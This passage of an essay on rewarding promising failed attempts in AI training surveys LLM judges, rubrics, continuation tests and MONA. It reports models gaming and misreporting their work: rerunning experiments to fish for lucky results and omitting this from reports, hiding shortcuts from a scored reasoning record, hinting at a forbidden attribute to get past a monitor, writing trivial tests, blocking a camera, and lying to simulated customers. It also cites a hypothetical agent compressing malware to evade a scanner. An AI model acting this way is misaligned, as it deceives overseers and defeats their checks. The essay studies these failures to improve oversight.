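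Judges can also be too strict. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) tested six recent configurations of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude as graders of an undergraduate discrete mathematics exam. With the original instructions, the models sometimes took off too many marks and failed to recognise valid partial reasoning. Telling them to give partial credit more liberally reduced the average error per question for every model family.

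The difference may arise because students' unfinished answers often look rough even when the idea is right, while language models write fluently even when the idea is wrong. The exam study didn't test this explanation, and the difference could also come from its instructions being stricter. If fluency does explain the difference, a judge that reacts to it will reject some promising attempts as well as accept hopeless ones. In the base-rate example, if the judge accepted only half of the promising attempts, 10 of the 108 rewarded failures would be promising, or about 9 percent.

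### A weak result in a good write-up

An overseer who rewards progress on a long research project may see little more than the system's own reports. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which such reports were misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with the self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues, which neither model had seen.

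Sol's method achieved 35 percent of that method's gain on a generous reading. The figure fell to 15 percent after the researchers allowed for how slow Sol's method was and left out gains from rerunning the same experiment. Fable's method gave no real improvement.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs. Because scores vary by chance, picking the best of several runs makes a useless method look better. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models' working notes show that both recognised the effect. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable's final report mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measurements, while Sol's left them out.

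The reports also described the new mechanisms in detail, though these had little effect, and barely mentioned the earlier work they were based on. Owen and Bye note that the reports weren't directly untrue. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the self-distillation method, which it had evidently memorised, but gave no source for it.

Someone who read only the reports would have seen an original idea, a detailed explanation and a measured gain, which is what a promising early result looks like. The researchers had to check every result to discover that the reports were misleading. They think the reruns were probably reward hacking, but leave open how much of the behaviour was deliberate and how much came from confusion. This was a single task, and it doesn't show that earlier training on human approval caused the misleading reports.

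The case closely fits Christiano's argument, because the number of reruns was in the record of how the models worked but largely missing from what they handed in. That record may become less informative if training scores it too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which reports that when a small training run scored such a record, the model mentioned its shortcuts less often but did not take fewer of them.

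## How can an overseer check that an attempt is promising?

An overseer who distrusts a favorable progress report can measure promise directly by comparing how often the policy succeeds when it continues the failed attempt with how often it succeeds when it starts from scratch under the same limits, but a reliable comparison can take many runs.

### Three successes in twenty

Suppose 3 of 20 continuations succeed (15 percent) and 1 of 20 fresh starts does (5 percent). This is weak evidence that the failed attempt helped, even though the success rate is three times as high. If the attempt made no difference, the four successes were equally likely to fall anywhere among the 40 runs, and at least three of them would be continuations about 30 percent of the time.

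If the true rates are p₁ and p₂ and each kind of run happens n times, the standard error of the measured difference is

√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

With rates of 15 and 5 percent and 20 runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 9 percentage points, nearly as large as the 10-point difference. The table gives the number of runs an overseer needs for an 80 percent chance of a clear result, meaning one that luck alone would produce less than 5 percent of the time.

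| Success from scratch | Success when continuing | Runs of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | about 15 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 0.1% | 1% | about 1,060 |

The test therefore takes little compute when a failure is nearly a solution and a great deal on the hardest problems. Using the same fresh starts for all failed attempts at a problem saves a little, and training has usually produced many of these starts already. If earlier training has established that the policy solves a problem 1 percent of the time, two successes in ten continuations are convincing, since a worthless attempt would lead to at least two less than once in 200 tests.

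Testing many failed attempts and keeping the best one brings back the problem of lucky reruns. Suppose the policy solves a problem 5 percent of the time, and an overseer runs 20 continuations from each of 20 worthless attempts. The chance that at least one attempt gets three or more successes is about 79 percent. The overseer should retest any attempt that does and estimate its promise from the new results alone. A cutoff of three successes would also exclude some promising attempts, because one that truly raises the success rate to 15 percent would fall short about 40 percent of the time.

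The continuations and the fresh starts need the same information. If only the continuations include an error report, a difference between the two may come from the report rather than the failed program. The results of Hübotter and colleagues make that a real possibility.

An accurate count can still mislead an overseer if the score is flawed, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *MONA* (2025). Their agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The applicant's nationality always determined the right answer in this artificial data, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. In one version, Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy's decisions followed the tone. The continuations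 did score better, but only because the agent had found a way around the rule.

### Criteria fixed in advance

Having a judge read each failed attempt once takes much less computation than continuing it many times. A rubric, a list of criteria for the task, makes the judge less likely to reward confident prose, especially if someone writes the rubric before seeing any attempts. The marking schemes that made proof graders less generous were rubrics of this kind.

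*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each criterion its own weight and treats the ordinary outcome reward as a rubric with one criterion, whether the answer matches the known one. For the grid problem described earlier, a rubric might give 4 points for a method that is fast enough on the largest grid, 1 for leaving out each cell's own value and 5 for passing every test. The dividing program passed 84 percent of the tests but would get only 1 point. The running-product and factoring programs would get 4 each.

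This rubric works because its author knew that speed was the difficulty. For an unsolved problem, an author can only list what a solution will probably need, and an attempt that finds a way to do without one of those things will lose points. Someone also has to write a rubric for every task, or check the ones a model writes.

Researchers use rubrics both where answers are checkable and where they aren't. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a project that combined checkable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either alone. Another project used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions that would have earned a reward based only on the final answer.

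Ye and Benton (2026) got less encouraging results in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan the first experiment for a proposed research project. Judging such a plan is close to judging promise, because the experiment hasn't been run yet. A stronger language model stood in for a human expert with limited time. The rewards came from a weaker judge, the same model as the policy before training.

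Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans, but required on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. Ye and Benton compared this gain with the gains from methods that used fewer expert judgements. Training with the weak judge, given only a general grading prompt, achieved 8 percent of the gain for stories and 39 percent for plans before the expert's scores began to fall.

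They then had the expert model compare its grades with the weak judge's on ten outputs and write rubrics. They used the three rubrics that brought the two judges' grades closest together, and wrote new ones when the expert's scores fell. The share rose to 35 percent for stories, with about 3,000 expert judgements. It was also about 35 percent for plans, which was no better than without a rubric.

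Those rubrics each applied to every story or every plan. Separate rubrics for each story topic produced very little improvement, and separate rubrics for each research proposal produced none. These results are discouraging for task-specific criteria, but each rubric drew on only two to six expert judgements, and Ye and Benton didn't search for the best rubrics as they had before.

New rubrics also stopped helping after the first round. A rubric can't rank attempts that meet all of its criteria, and in later rounds of the story task, the policy earned nearly full marks from the weak judge even under a new rubric. The expert's scores did not rise in those rounds.

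### Comparing forecasts with results

The overseer can also check a sample of the judge's forecasts by continuing those failed attempts and seeing what happens. Continuing each of 10,000 failures 20 times would take 200,000 runs, but a sample of 100 would take only 2,000 and is enough to show how far to trust the judge on the rest. The sample has to include failures that the judge rejected, or the overseer will never discover the promising ones it missed.

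Suppose a judge forecasts how often the policy will succeed from each of four failed attempts, and the overseer then measures the actual rates. For training with GRPO, the overseer should compare the advantages computed from the forecasts with those computed from the measured rates.

| Attempt | Forecast | Measured | Advantage from forecast | Advantage from measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | +30 | 0 |
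| B | 40% | 30% | +10 | +20 |
| C | 20% | 0% | −10 | −10 |
| D | 0% | 0% | −30 | −10 |

The judge's forecasts are three times too high on average, and they rank A above B even though B is more promising. But the judge's advantages have a correlation of about 0.55 with the true advantages, so training on the forecasts should still help on balance. Ye and Benton derive this from a simplified model of training, in which each output's probability changes in proportion to the judge's advantage. The average true score then changes in proportion to the average product of the judge's advantage and the true advantage, which is positive here.

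The correlation is only a rough guide. In some runs, the expert's scores fell even though the correlation was positive. The correlation also declined during training, as the policy moved towards outputs that the judge overrated. Measuring it well took about a thousand expert judgements.

Ye and Benton retrained the judge to keep up with the policy. The judge first learned to imitate the expert's written assessments of the untrained policy's work. Then, every few hundred training steps, the expert assessed new outputs from the current policy, and the judge learned from those assessments too. The table gives the share of the possible gain that each method achieved.

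| Judge | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| General prompt, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics, rewritten between rounds | 35% | about 35% |
| Retrained, fewer expert judgements | about 80% | 100% |
| Retrained, more expert judgements | 100% | 100% |

For stories, getting the whole gain took a third as many expert judgements as training on the expert directly, and getting 80 percent of it took as little as a twentieth. For plans, a tenth was enough for the whole gain.

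The expert's comments were more useful for training the judge than its scores. A judge trained on the comments without the scores did as well as one trained on both, while a judge trained on the scores alone gave poor guidance within 200 steps of every update, even with as much data as the version that used the most resources. An overseer who asks people to rate failed attempts should therefore also ask them to explain their ratings.

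The judge also needs to be updated before the policy learns to exploit it, because Ye and Benton found it difficult to repair a policy that already had. Even when they trained on the expert's scores, the outputs became too alike if training went on too long, and they had to stop the runs early by hand.

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks, with a language model as the expert. The results show that a weak judge can keep up with a better one, but nobody carried out the research plans, so the study doesn't show whether either judge can tell which experiments will work. To assess promise, an overseer could replace the expert's opinions with measured success rates, much as Setlur and colleagues did when they trained models to predict a prover's progress.

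### Approval without waiting for the result

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow. MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") replaces those later rewards with the overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how much the step improves the prospects of the task. The policy can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

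A two-step programming task illustrates the difference. The policy first wrote ten tests for a problem, and a language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The policy then wrote a program, and its reward for the program was the fraction of its own tests that the program passed. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program score.

Suppose the policy can write either thorough tests or trivial ones, and that either set would score 0.9 for correctness. Its program passes 60 percent of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones.

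| Tests written | Credit for writing them, ordinary training | Credit for writing them, MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 + 0.60 = 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because they make the next step easier. MONA gives the policy no reason to prefer them.

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 such problems, with ten runs of each method. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests. Its programs earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA produced better programs, although they earned lower rewards. The model also tried simple tests under MONA, so the better results weren't just due to it never discovering that trick. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise so good at these problems that it had little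 room to improve. They think this affected how it explored and learned.

The main loan experiment had a similar result. An agent that ignores nationality can match at most 70 percent of the decisions in the data. With +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, its average score is at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The agent from ordinary training scored higher, which is possible only by using nationality, while the MONA agent scored close to 0.4.

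A third task involves longer plans. On a four-by-four grid, an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step that doesn't do this. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, so the agent should earn this reward only once. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes in.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for this task. Heath also replaced their perfect approval, which they calculated from a policy that behaves as intended, with the predictions of a simple trained model.

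| Training | Blocks the camera | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Ordinary training probably leads to cheating less reliably than the first two rows suggest, because Farquhar and colleagues plotted the best of three runs, and one of their three ordinary runs never learned to block the camera. The last row is even less certain because it comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, but it shows that MONA's success with a perfect overseer may not carry over to a realistic one.

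Imperfect approval can still be useful. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the perfect approval, the agent behaved as intended less consistently. But even with large errors, they could restore good performance by letting the agent take some later rewards into account, and it still didn't cheat. Random errors are a milder test than the systematic errors that real judges make.

MONA also avoids the problem in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, where the intermediate state has a value of about 97 and the goal about 99. An agent that adds up these values over time does well by staying in the intermediate state, but a MONA agent considers only the next step, so it moves to the goal, which has the higher value.

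### Plans that nobody foresees

If training relies on approval, the policy gets no credit for a good plan that the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder. An overseer scoring moves by expected usefulness would have discouraged it, so MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move.

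This doesn't limit the policy to what the overseer can do. Suppose the overseer correctly estimates how well a human expert would do after each possible step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a policy does at least as well as the expert if it always takes the step with the highest estimate. It can do better, because the expert might not have chosen that step. If the estimates instead describe how well the best possible policy would do, MONA finds the best policy. Both proofs assume accurate estimates, which are hard to get for a failed attempt at an unsolved problem.

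MONA also doesn't stop a single step from looking better than it is. A policy that writes a whole proof in one step can still earn approval for a persuasive outline, and the programming agent could still write code that listed the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough to judge accurately. They also cite an objection by Richard Ngo, a researcher in AI alignment, that a model might learn to pursue longer-term aims of its own even if training rewards only one step at a time. MONA removes the incentive for long-term cheating but doesn't guarantee that none occurs. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the systems of the time didn't need MONA, because developers could still detect and correct most cheating.

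### Should foresight or results decide?

In a 2025 essay quoted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue for rewarding results. They warn that rewards based on what people think of an action put an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that people undervalue. This objection is especially serious for unsolved problems. If every approach that experts consider promising has already failed, rewarding attempts that look promising to them may lead the policy back to the same approaches.

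Another weakness of forecasts is that the system can influence them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant with customers simulated by a language model. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the customers could not. A customer's benefit was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on the price. When the reward was the customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose but the average benefit fell below zero, so the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the assistant claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when none did.

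Liang and colleagues then simulated what happened after the purchase before asking for the rating. The benefit rose during training and ended above zero. They argue that this works even if the simulation is inaccurate, as long as the assistant's claims can't affect it. The same reasoning favours continuation tests over a judge's opinion, since an optimistic summary can raise the judge's forecast without making the method any more likely to work.

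The best argument for foresight is that rewarding results also rewards every hidden way of producing them. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending malicious software, while a scanner checks the code it sends. If the agent learns from its profits, it is rewarded for compressing the code to get past the scanner. Under MONA, compression gets no extra reward, because it doesn't make the plan look more useful to the overseer. This is true even if the overseer has never thought of the trick. Farquhar and colleagues say that feedback after the outcome, as Liang and colleagues propose, may reduce flattery but gives an agent reason to manipulate the outcome over several steps. As evidence, they point to the loan agent that steered a frozen copy of itself.

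Which risk is greater depends largely on whether earlier steps can corrupt the final score. A sound proof checker applies the same rules to a finished proof however it was found, so an overseer can reward a step as surprising as AlphaGo's Move 37 without understanding it. A good result is much less reassuring when the policy writes its own tests or prepares the evidence for a later decision.

Retraining a judge on measured results is a compromise, because the policy is still rewarded only for the judge's forecast, but the forecast gradually comes to reflect what worked. Farquhar and colleagues would object that this lets results influence the reward again, since a judge that learns from successful cheating will start to approve of the steps that lead to it. They expect safety to decline as approval depends more on outcomes, but nobody has measured how quickly it declines in a realistic setting.
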